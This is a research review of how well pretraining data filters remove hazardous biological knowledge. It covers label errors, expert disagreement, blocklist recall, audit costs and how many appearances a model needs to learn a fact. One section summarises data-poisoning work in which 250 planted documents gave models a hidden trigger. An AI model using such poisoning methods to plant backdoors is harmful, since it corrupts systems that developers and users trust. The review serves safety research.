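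Palacios and colleagues conclude that these systems are limited by specification, because nobody had told the model that local identifiers counted. Their main evidence is that the longer prompt recovered 79% of the local identifiers that Sonnet had missed. But local identifiers made up only 29% of Sonnet's misses on the original labels. The rest were mostly ordinary identifiers, such as names and dates, which the first prompt already covered. The explanation accounts for many more of the misses on the corrected labels. Sonnet missed about 269 identifiers in the ten notes, and roughly 226 of them were local terms that the annotators had also left out, though these notes were the most likely to show the effect.

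Instructions about what to keep also helped. When the team added examples of harmless text that models had wrongly removed, such as clock times and drug doses, precision rose by an average of five points across seven models.

A better specification worked in Houston because an expert could recognise "Mark Wallace Tower" as identifying. The missing rule was easy to write once somebody had seen the example.

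### What faulty labels do to a recall figure

Suppose a test set contains *N* items that should go, and the labels omit a share *g* of them. A filter catches a share *r* of the labelled items and a share *s* of the omitted ones. It therefore catches (1 − *g*)*N* × *r* labelled items and *gN* × *s* omitted items. Dividing the total by *N* gives

true recall = (1 − *g*)*r* + *gs*

The tester sees only *r*, which differs from true recall by *g*(*r* − *s*). If the labels omit 5% of the items and the measured recall is 98%, the result depends on how the filter does on the omitted items:

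| Share of omitted items the filter catches | True recall |
|---|---|
| 98% | 98.0% |
| 50% | 95.6% |
| 0% | 93.1% |

In the middle row, the share of items that the filter misses more than doubles, from 2% to 4.4%.

The ten Texas notes allow a rough check on which row is realistic. In those notes, *g* was 227 out of 1,758, or 12.9%, and *r* was 97.2%. Recall on the corrected labels was 84.7%, so *s* must have been close to zero, meaning that Sonnet with the ordinary prompt caught practically none of the identifiers the annotators omitted. With a prompt that named the local types and gave examples of what to keep, it caught 222 of the 227, and the bias nearly disappeared.

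If all 414 disputed removals were of real identifiers, the original labels for the full set of notes omitted at least 7% of the identifiers. A system with 96% recall measured against those labels would have a true recall of about 89% if it caught none of the omitted identifiers.

Omitted items are not a random selection, which is why *s* can be so low. People leave out what is unfamiliar or what the guidelines fail to mention, and a filter that follows the same guidelines will probably leave out the same things. Training a filter on faulty labels could make this worse, because every unmarked item is then an example of text to keep. (How much such errors matter to the finished language model is a separate question, which experiments can test by corrupting labels before training.)

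A developer can't calculate *g* from the labels alone, but can estimate it using two independent readers. If one finds *a* items, the other finds *b*, and *c* items are on both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. This assumes that the readers' oversights are unrelated. Neamatullah and colleagues' clinicians found an average of 81% of the identifiers individually and 94% in pairs, so both members of a typical pair found about 68%. The formula would give a total of 0.81 × 0.81 / 0.68, or about 96.5% of the real number, which is close but leaves out some of the identifiers that both readers found hard.

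All of this assumes there is a true set of items to find, which is reasonable for names and telephone numbers.

### The votes on bird flu

Measuring how much experts agree on what counts as hazardous knowledge would require several specialists to label the same papers independently. Committees that review dual-use research (research that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes) discuss each case before making a recommendation, so their votes are only a rough substitute for independent labels. Still, one pair of decisions is informative.

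In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers about whether H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread between mammals. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside scientists and security specialists, for advice on publication. That December the government announced that the board had unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

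At the end of March 2012 the board considered revised versions of both papers. This time it voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

The board changed its mind for several reasons. The revised papers explained the findings more clearly, and the members had heard new information about risks and benefits, some of it not public. They now gave more weight to the possibility that the details would help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. Nobody had found a practical way to send the withheld parts only to the people who needed them, and experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February had also favoured full publication. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted with the minority, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the March meeting in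 a way that favoured publication.

With a vote of 12 to 6, two members picked at random would disagree 47% of the time, a far higher rate than any in the clinical record. But the board saw these papers only because they were difficult, so it would be wrong to treat 47% as typical. Most documents in a pretraining corpus are nothing like them. Any two virologists would agree, for example, that a soup recipe is harmless.

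I put more weight on the Kawaoka paper. The board reached opposite conclusions about it roughly four months apart, and was unanimous both times. The text had changed in between, so this was not pure inconsistency, but high agreement among experts on one day is still weak evidence that their label will last.

Reviewers can agree about nearly all of a corpus and still disagree about which documents are hazardous, because most documents are obviously harmless. Suppose two reviewers each flag 1,000 documents out of 100,000, and only 500 are on both lists. They agree about 99% of the corpus, but each leaves out half of the documents the other flags. A filter that removes 98% of the first reviewer's list and nothing else has a true recall of 98% by that reviewer's labels and about 49% by the other's.

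### Why the judgement is hard

Unlike identifying a telephone number, judging whether information is hazardous requires considering who might read it and what is already known. The details in the H5N1 papers might have helped an attacker, but they might also have helped a laboratory in a country with infected poultry recognise a dangerous strain early. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta months before the board gave its advice, so withholding the details could have only a limited effect.

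Both problems are worse for a pretraining filter. A developer doesn't know who will use the model. A paper that assumes years of laboratory training may be useless to a novice reading it alone, but more useful to one with a capable model to explain it. An expert who judges the paper by itself may therefore underrate its hazard.

Combinations cause a different kind of disagreement, which also appears in work on personal data. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) shows a short paragraph marked by two annotators. Both marked the same direct identifiers, a man's name and a case number, but they agreed on only one of the four indirect identifiers marked. Both marked a date, but only one marked "British", and only the other marked "Kingdom of Sweden" and "researcher".

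Both choices could be sensible, because removing one detail makes the others less revealing. But the usual ways of reconciling annotators work badly here. Removing only what both had marked would delete the date and leave the nationality, the country and the occupation, which neither annotator chose to do. The choice of annotator also affects whether one program in the example looks better than the other. Each program found one of the first annotator's two indirect identifiers, but one found two of the second annotator's three and the other found only one.

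The same could happen with component facts in science. Two experts might each break up a dangerous combination of facts by removing a different one, and a filter that removed only the facts both experts chose would remove neither.

Another option is to remove whatever any expert flags. This works well for clinical notes. When Neamatullah and colleagues pooled the labels of three clinicians, recall rose by 17 points and precision fell by only one, since nearly everything a clinician marks is identifying. When experts truly disagree, pooling their lists removes more disputed material. In the example with two reviewers, it would remove 1,500 documents, including 1,000 that one reviewer considered harmless. A developer might still do this out of caution, but adding a third expert could make the list longer without making it more correct.

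### Would broad topic labels avoid the problem?

A developer could instead label documents by topic. People can decide whether a paper is about virology without judging how an attacker might use it. A filter for influenza research would have removed both H5N1 papers without anyone having to vote on them.

Topic labels would very likely make reviewers more consistent, and the clinical rules are a good precedent. Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove every date more specific than a year that relates to the patient, whether or not the date could identify anyone. Annotators don't have to judge the risk, and the German team's agreement on dates was 0.98. Agreement fell to 0.28 for the catch-all category, where annotators do have to use judgement.

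Clearer guidelines wouldn't make annotators perfectly consistent. A history of smallpox vaccination or a hospital hygiene manual mentions viruses without clearly being virology. Even for the names of hospitals and departments, a fairly concrete category, agreement between Kolditz and colleagues' annotators was only 0.90, partly because they disagreed about where a name began or ended. Clearer guidelines can probably resolve most such cases, as they did in Jena.

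The larger difficulty is that choosing the topics still requires a judgement of harm. Reviewers who apply the list faithfully will agree with one another even if the list is wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that the list is right. Suppose a tenth of the hazardous documents in a corpus fall outside the chosen topics, and the filter catches 98% of those inside and none of those outside. By the formula above, its true recall is 88%, but tests against the topic labels would measure it as 98%. A wider list of topics would shrink that gap but would also remove more harmless science.

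I still think topic labels are the better starting point. They replace thousands of separate judgements about harm with a short list that a developer can show to outside experts, who can say what is missing.

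## What share of hazardous documents do current pretraining filters catch?

Nobody has published a measurement of this share on a real pretraining corpus. The best available figure is 98%, for O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, but the test documents were mostly scientific papers like those that supplied the blocklist's terms. The share is probably lower on ordinary web pages, though nobody knows by how much, and the leading developers describe their own filters in too little detail to help.

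### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

The filter starts from topic labels taken from WMDP, a public set of test questions and papers about knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The biology part of WMDP contains 24,453 papers with proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology.

O'Brien and colleagues made the blocklist in three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, read 15,231 of the proxy papers and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text.
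2. The same model looked at each term on its own and dropped those unrelated to biological risk.
3. The team kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers.

This left 6,178 terms, many of which are common in harmless biology. A random sample of the list includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells. A single term is weak evidence that a document is hazardous, so the filter flags only documents that contain at least two.

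The classifier scores each flagged document in chunks, and one high-scoring chunk is enough to remove the whole document. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, so an estimated 1% chance of proxy knowledge was roughly enough for removal. Because the classifier runs only on flagged documents, the whole procedure used less than 1% as much computing as training.

Training ran in two phases, 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens with much more science in the mix. The team could use a different filter in each phase:

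| Setting | Removed from main phase | Removed from final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: blocklist alone throughout | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak: blocklist alone, then blocklist and classifier in the final phase | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Weakest: blocklist and classifier throughout, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The names are a little misleading, because the weak and strong settings are identical for the first ten-elevenths of training. O'Brien and colleagues kept the same filter in the 2026 version of their paper.

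The main phase drew on about 410 million documents. The strong filter deleted about 34.5 million of them, and the weakest deleted fewer than 4 million. The classifier can only put back documents that the blocklist has flagged, so no setting can have higher recall than the blocklist alone.

### Where the 98% comes from

The team tested the blocklist on documents that it had kept out of training:

| Test documents | With proxy knowledge | Without |
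|---|---|---|
| Original labelled documents, mostly scientific papers | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Rewritten versions of those documents | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 1,027 | 6,637 |

On the first two rows, the blocklist had 98.0% recall and 58% precision. With the web pages added, recall was 98.2% and precision 44%.

These are good results for such a simple tool, but the test was easy. The 2,444 proxy papers come from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms. The rewritten versions add less variety than you would expect from their number. A language model turned each paper into a lecture, an article and an exam, and it was told to keep all technical terminology in the lecture and the article. A blocklist searches for that terminology, so it should do about as well on the rewrites as on the originals.

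Including the web pages was bound to raise measured recall, because the team had drawn them from pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so every one counted as a catch. Recall was 98.02% on the 9,782 proxy documents without the web pages and 98.21% on the 10,809 documents with them, but the number of misses was about 194 in both cases.

That leaves no evidence about hazardous web pages with fewer than two blocklist terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the filter's performance on the actual corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They infer from the finished models' low test scores that recall was high enough.

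The 98% is most like a clinical system's score on notes like those it was built on, which often fell when researchers tried the system on notes from elsewhere. A blocklist taken from journal articles could likewise miss a page that explains virology in everyday words, or a transcript of somebody talking about it.

The precision figures also depend on the test. In the version without web pages, 43% of the documents contained proxy knowledge, so a filter that deleted everything would have had 43% precision. Llama's labels give a better estimate of precision on the web. Llama labeled about 75,000 flagged web pages, and marked about 8,500 of them, or 11%, as containing proxy knowledge. Even with the classifier, the filter removed a news report about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament.

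If that 11% holds for everything the strong filter deleted from the main phase, the filter caught about 3.9 million documents with proxy knowledge, or about 1% of the corpus. This rough estimate is probably high, because Llama was instructed to count borderline documents as proxy knowledge. It is still useful, because calculating recall requires an estimate of how many documents the filter caught as well as how many it missed.

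### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered and unfiltered data and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing at random gets 25% right. The tests discussed here are closed-book, so the models had no documents to consult.

In the completion version, the testers score each of the four answers separately. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for the answer's length, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. In the multiple-choice version, the model sees all four answers together, which makes guessing easier. To limit that, the team removed the 405 of 1,273 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly without being shown the question.

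| Model | Completion (1,076 questions) | Multiple choice (868 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.3% | 43.0% |
| Strong filter | 24.4% | 35.4% |
| Weak filter | 26.8% | 34.0% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% |

With this many questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so both filtered models were at chance on the completion test and clearly above it on the multiple-choice test. The strong filter removed all of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance on completion, but only 42% of it on multiple choice.

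Shortcuts, meaning ways to guess the right answer from the options without knowing the subject, probably explain much of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for a related result, in which tampering with the models' internal activity worked surprisingly well on multiple choice but not on completion. WMDP does contain shortcuts, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the full set of biology questions. Removing the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone did not get rid of every shortcut, because a question stayed in the test if even one model got it wrong. The best guesser, Llama 3.3 70B, had picked the right answer to 54.7% of all the questions without seeing them. Subtracting the 405 leaves it with about 291 correct answers out of 868, or 34%, which is almost exactly what the filtered models scored. The other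 two models would have got 29% and 27%.

Another result fits this explanation. The team also trained filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false. The researchers expected scores to drop, but they often rose. A model should not learn correct answers from false papers, though it may get better at picking the option that sounds right.

Shortcuts may not account for the whole gap. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, so a model with fragments of knowledge might rule out two wrong options even if it couldn't find the right answer unaided. The strong filter also cut scores on the 405 guessable questions from 73% to 49%, so the unfiltered model must have been using some biology on them, even if only to guess better. Showing the filtered models the options without the questions could separate the two explanations. If they still scored about 35%,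 shortcuts would be enough to explain the result.

The completion scores are good evidence that the filter removed most of what a model this size needs to answer these questions. They are weaker evidence of its recall on hazardous text in general. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, which left little room for its score to fall. The questions also come from the same collection of papers as the blocklist, so if that collection lacks some branch of hazardous knowledge, the filter will miss it and the test won't cover it.

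### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic has also tried this on its own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. They had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version of it that does not refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions.

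The team built six kinds of detector, from a list of names to a prompt that asked Sonnet to judge each document. The prompted Sonnet did best on the generated documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model that the team had trained on labelled examples came second with 0.94, which implies recall of at least 89%. The team used the small model to scan the corpus because running Sonnet over all of it would have cost too much.

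The team then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, one with filtered data and the other with unfiltered data. The chosen filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since chance is 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly.

In another version of the filter, Chen and colleagues added the prompted Sonnet, their best detector, as a second check after the small model. The score on the hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the generated ones. If Sonnet was used to confirm the small model's flags, it presumably restored documents that should have been removed. Burkin's confirmation step on nursing notes failed in the same way.

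The detector that ranked first on the test documents made the filter worse on the real corpus, which is a good reason to be careful with any recall figure from a convenient test set, including the 98%.

Chen and colleagues also checked the filter's precision by reading samples of what it had flagged, and found that they matched the target. No comparable check is available for the documents the filter kept, so it is hard to tell why two-thirds of the model's advantage survived. Some of it may come from documents the filter missed, and some from shortcuts or from harmless science that helps with the questions. The unfiltered model was not making much use of one shortcut, choosing the longest answer, since its score of 33.7% is well below the 46% that this shortcut earns on the biology questions.

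O'Brien and colleagues' filter had the larger effect of the two projects, though the models and questions differ too much for a strict comparison. It also deleted more than 8% of all documents with little effect on general test scores. O'Brien and colleagues write in their blog post that this made them think filters remove too little more often than too much.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download in August 2025. The model card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), says OpenAI filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had already built for GPT-4o. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers found an implementation of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.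 Casper and colleagues think success may depend on details of the implementation, but they can't say which ones, because model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed and how much computing it spent on filtering.

Documents from 2026 are not much more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists "safety filtering" among the steps applied to public datasets, along with quality filtering and deduplication. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions the composition of the pretraining data as one source of the model's better alignment. Anthropic's system card, *Claude Fable 5*, says that the company used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification", which could mean classifying documents for weapons knowledge, spam or bad grammar.

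Some developers don't seem to filter for hazardous knowledge yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves harm-specific detection to future work.

Apertus is a family of models from Swiss public institutions. In the *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Xu, Turki and colleagues report that they respected website owners' opt-outs and excluded restrictively licensed material. The first version's data pipeline also removed personal information. None of these steps targets weapons knowledge, but the training data is public, so outsiders could run any filter on it and count what the filter misses, which they cannot do with OpenAI's or Anthropic's data.

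Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies avoid revealing pretraining details because of competition and copyright worries. These are understandable reasons to keep a corpus secret but weaker reasons to withhold a recall figure, because a developer could publish the figure and describe the test documents while revealing very little about the corpus.

### How many documents would an audit have to read?

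The simplest way to look for misses in a real corpus is to read a random sample of what the filter kept. Reviewers for Neamatullah and colleagues read cleaned nursing notes and found about one miss per 3,700 words.

In a pretraining corpus, misses are much further apart. If the strong filter caught 3.9 million proxy documents and its recall really is 98%, it missed about 80,000, or one in every 4,700 documents it kept. Documents in this corpus average about 900 words, so there is one miss in roughly every four million words.

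Most samples of a reasonable size will therefore contain no misses, but such a sample still limits how large the share of misses is likely to be. Let *p* be the share of kept documents that are misses. The probability that *n* random kept documents include no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is very close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. An auditor who reads *n* random documents and finds no misses can be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

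The strong filter passed about 375 million documents. A limit of 20,000 misses is one in about 18,800, so the auditor has to read three times that many, or roughly 56,000 documents, without finding a miss. At two minutes each, this would take one expert about 1,900 hours, or a working year. A large company could afford that, but it would have been a serious extra cost for O'Brien and colleagues, whose computing contract for all their training runs came to $476,000.

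In practice the work would probably be greater:

- **The sample may contain a hit.** One hit raises the number of documents needed for the same limit to about 89,000. This can easily happen with a good filter. If only 5,000 misses existed, a sample of 56,000 would still contain at least one of them 53% of the time.
- **Readers overlook things.** If an expert notices 81% of the hazardous documents, as the average clinician did with identifiers, the sample has to grow to about 69,000.
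- **Readers raise false alarms.** An expert who wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand would flag about 56 in the sample. Other experts would have to review them all, and they might disagree, as the biosecurity board did over the bird flu papers.

The recall implied by 20,000 misses depends on how much hazardous text the corpus contains. For proxy knowledge, the limit is very strict: with 3.9 million documents caught, 20,000 misses would mean a recall of 99.5%. A far smaller audit would still be useful. If an expert read 2,000 random documents and found no proxy knowledge, the number of misses would be below about 560,000 and recall above 87%. This would take about two weeks and provide more information about the open web than the published test does.

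Truly hazardous text is presumably much rarer than proxy knowledge, and for rare text the same audit gives a much weaker bound on recall. If a filter that targets only such text catches 20,000 documents, showing that it missed fewer than 20,000 others establishes only that it caught at least half. To establish 98% recall, the auditor would have to show that it missed no more than about 400. That would mean checking nearly three million documents without finding a hazardous one, which is more than any team of experts is going to read.

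### What stratified sampling can save

An auditor can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the documents into groups and reading more from the groups where the filter is likely to have missed hazardous documents. A model that is cheap to run could score all 375 million kept documents for suspicious content, and the experts could concentrate on the top 1%, about 3.75 million.

Stratified sampling is clearly better for finding out what a filter misses. Suppose that there are 80,000 misses and that 90% of them are in the top group. About one in 52 documents in that group would be a miss, so reading 3,000 of them would turn up nearly 60. Reading 3,000 documents sampled from the whole corpus would have about an even chance of turning up none.

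If the experts find nothing in the top 1%, that doesn't prove that few misses exist. The misses could still be in the other 99%, and ruling that out takes about as many readings as before. The saving depends on an assumption about where the misses are. If a developer has good grounds to believe that at least half of them are in the top group, it only needs to show that this group contains fewer than 10,000. That takes about 1,100 readings with no misses found, a fiftieth of the original number.

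The scoring model is the weak point, because if its training labels have the same gaps as the filter's, it will give low scores to the documents the filter missed. Sonnet and the annotators shared such a gap in the Texas cancer notes. A developer can test the scoring model by planting known proxy documents of many kinds in the corpus and checking how many rank in the top 1%. But this test covers only the kinds of document that someone thought to plant.

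### Likely blind spots

The published experiments left out some kinds of hazardous documents. Little is known about how much harm comes from missing a whole category. *DETER* (2026), which studies a way to suppress medical knowledge during pretraining, does not resolve the effect of missed subdomains.

**Other languages.** O'Brien and colleagues filtered an English corpus with a classifier trained only on English text. Production models train on many more languages. OpenAI describes the public datasets behind GPT-6 Astra as multilingual, and the first Apertus models trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. An English blocklist would still catch some foreign papers, because species names and laboratory abbreviations often stay the same across languages, but it would miss translated terms. Evidence from clinical data suggests that filters can improve in other languages, since more varied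 training examples nearly closed a similar gap for names and addresses in Zambare and colleagues' tests. For hazardous knowledge, though, a developer would need experts who can label documents in each language, and Casper and colleagues still list filtering across languages as an open problem.

**Scanned text.** Software that turns scanned pages into text makes mistakes, and a blocklist misses a term if even one letter is wrong. If the software misreads 1% of characters, a 15-letter term survives intact 86% of the time, falling to 46% if it misreads 5%. A long paper that repeats its terms would still be flagged, so the risk of missing hazardous text is mostly in short documents and poor scans. Blocklists can't match words in pages that enter training as images. Apertus 1.5, for example, converts images and audio into numerical codes and learns from those directly. For such data, a developer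 needs a separate filter or has to extract the text first and filter that.

**Code.** Programs and data files can contain technical knowledge while using very little of the vocabulary found in journal articles. The little evidence available concerns false positives rather than missed documents. Most of what O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that includes programming, was probably harmless, such as a question about how to make a program harder to reverse-engineer. The blocklist alone and the two-stage filter also disagreed much more on these posts than on scientific papers. A filter with so many false positives in technical discussion probably hasn't learned to recognize hazardous material in that form, so its recall on such text should be tested separately.

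Developers now train on a good deal of text written by models. Anthropic says the data for Claude Fable 5 included text generated by other models. If a model that has learned hazardous knowledge writes training text for a new one, it can pass some of that knowledge on in plainer words than the original papers used. Blocklists built from journal articles are badly suited to catching such text, but O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier partly on generated lectures and exams, which should help somewhat. Chen and colleagues had the reverse problem, because they tested their filter on generated text and then applied it to real documents. A developer can lower the risk by also filtering generated text and by using a model trained on filtered data to write it.

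## How much does a model learn from what the filter misses?

A model usually learns little from a few scattered misses, but it can learn much more from misses that share a wording, a format or a subject. Larger models also seem to need less repetition.

### How often must a fact appear?

*Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers added invented facts to a model's pretraining data. Each time a fact appeared, the model became slightly more likely to produce it, but this gain faded unless the fact appeared again.

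In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's accuracy on a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They generated 200 to 300 differently worded short documents for each fact and mixed them into the training data of a model with 360 million weights. On four-choice questions in English, the model scored about 34% on facts absent from its training data. Accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 or so appearances of a fact and levelled off at about 96% near 1,000.

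The curve is roughly logarithmic, so a model learns the most from a fact's early appearances, and there is no safe number of appearances below which it learns nothing. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a similar pattern in real corpora, where the chance that OLMo, an open model, would recall a fact rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency.

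Models can learn much faster when training concentrates on a few items. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), most pretrained models could recall ordinary sentences almost perfectly after three exposures. But this training used a small set of sentences, whereas in pretraining billions of other tokens separate one appearance of a fact from the next. Reciting a sentence is also easier than answering a question about it.

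A model that answers questions about a fact wrongly may still retain some of what it learned. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact after another and looked at 54 cases in which the model later failed every question about an earlier fact. Training had made the original statement more probable, and in the median case 69% of that increase remained. Those facts had received concentrated training, so stray documents in a pretraining corpus probably have a much weaker lasting effect.

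### What changes with model size

Small models can fail to learn a rare fact however long they train. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million weights learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Above 30%, accuracy began to climb. Gu and colleagues found the same sudden change with a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line.

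One proposed explanation for why models learn little from rare facts is limited storage. A model lowers its total prediction error most by storing what reduces error most per unit of capacity, and storing a rare fact reduces it very little.

This also helps explain why Gaber and colleagues needed only a few hundred appearances of each fact. At 300 appearances, each fact made up roughly eight of every ten million training tokens. The failed run with biographies used a model a fifth of the size, and each detail about a person made up only about one in ten million tokens.

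The threshold falls as models grow. If *M* is the number of weights, Gu and colleagues measured

lowest frequency that the model learns ∝ 1 / *M*^1.15

so a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found the same tendency in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears online.

This weakens a filter with fixed recall, because developers usually give a larger model more text. Suppose the model and the corpus both grow tenfold. With a threshold frequency 14 times lower, the larger model needs about 30% fewer appearances of a fact to learn it, for example 210 instead of 300. If the added text resembles the old text, ten times as many documents containing the fact also get past the filter. The formula comes from fairly small models and invented biographies, so the exact numbers may not hold for the largest models.

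### Why 250 documents can plant a trigger

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) got a strong effect from very few training documents. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

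In another test, on a model with 6.9 billion weights, a trigger switched the output from English to German. Again, the number of planted documents mattered far more than their share of the data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) conclude from these results in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models will need increasingly accurate filters.

Models trained on data filtered by O'Brien and colleagues scored at chance on the completion test, even though the filter missed an estimated 80,000 documents, 320 times as many as Souly and colleagues planted.

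Learning a trigger is a much smaller task than learning a technical field. All 250 planted documents taught the same response to the same phrase, while 80,000 missed documents cover many different facts. The response also required no new expertise, since gibberish contains no knowledge and the model that switched to German had presumably learned some German already. In Gu and colleagues' terms, a trigger takes little capacity to store and reduces the error on hundreds of tokens in every planted document. To help someone with a technical project, a model needs to learn many facts and combine them correctly.

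Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more data. Their result is most relevant to a filter that repeatedly misses the same short piece of information.

### Twenty survivors or three hundred

Suppose a hazardous fact appears in 1,000 documents and a filter catches 98% of hazardous documents. If the misses are independent, about 20 of the 1,000 documents will get through, and the number will usually be between 11 and 29.

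Now suppose that the filter misses every lecture transcript and very little else. Transcripts make up only 1.5% of all hazardous documents, so overall recall can still be 98%. But some facts may come up in transcripts far more often than others:

| How the filter misses documents | Overall recall | Documents with the fact that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 98% | about 20 |
| All transcripts, which hold 5% of the fact's appearances | 98% | about 55 |
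| All transcripts, which hold 30% of the fact's appearances | 98% | about 304 |

On Gaber and colleagues' curve, 20 appearances are near the bottom and 304 are close to where it starts to flatten. A developer who knows only the filter's recall can't tell which case applies.

If a model needs about 300 appearances to learn a fact well and the filter's misses are independent, a filter with 98% recall determines whether the model learns facts that appear in 300 to 15,000 documents. The model would not have learned rarer facts well anyway, and more common ones still appear at least 300 times after filtering. In practice these limits are not sharp, because learning is gradual.

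Documents that escape together don't all teach equally well:

- **Language.** When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on English and Arabic, an appearance in one language was worth only 0.9% of an appearance in the other when they asked questions in that other language. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 7 billion weights. At those rates, 300 Arabic documents would be worth between 3 and 18 English ones to somebody asking in English. They would count in full for somebody asking in Arabic. Languages that share an alphabet and technical terms with English may also pass on more.
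- **Wording.** Gaber and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models need to see a fact in varied phrasings before they can use it flexibly. Three hundred near-copies of one passage should therefore teach less than 300 separate explanations.
- **Source.** Developers often repeat and rephrase their best sources, while training may not even get through all the web text once. A miss in a curated collection of papers could therefore count several times.

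A short list of facts that a filter misses could teach a model more per token than the long papers the facts came from. When Gu and colleagues added one-line summaries to a set of real biographies, their model learned about 20 times as many facts, though the summaries made the set only 30% longer.

### Removing medicine from the corpus

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested filtering out a whole field of knowledge. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while leaving biology intact. They counted diagnosis, treatment, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not public health or psychology. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on educational web pages.

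Rathi and Radford compared two kinds of filter. One deletes a whole document if a classifier labels it medical. The other classifies each token in context, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. The token filter has two versions, neither of which trains the model to predict medical tokens. The milder version leaves those tokens in the input, while the stricter one replaces them with a placeholder.

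Labelling individual tokens by hand would have been very slow, so Rathi and Radford used an existing tool that splits a language model's internal activity into separate features. They picked out about 600 features that respond to medical text, used them to label a sample of tokens, and trained a small classifier on that sample to label the corpus.

Filtering whole documents was imprecise. About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, but the document filter flagged only 18%, so nearly 60% contained some medical text and stayed in the corpus. About half of the tokens in the flagged documents were not medical.

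To compare the filters, Rathi and Radford worked out how many times more compute a filtered model used than an unfiltered one would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, this "compute slowdown" was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with the stricter token filter.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. If training compute grows with the square of model size, as it roughly does in runs of this kind, the largest model in the series used only about 900 times as much as the smallest. The 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any Rathi and Radford trained for the comparison.

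Other tests also favoured the token filter, but less strongly. Models with either kind of filter scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but in free-form answers to health questions, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, while document filtering reduced them less. The document-filtered model could still write fluent answers that made no sense. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it said that a cold typically occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F.

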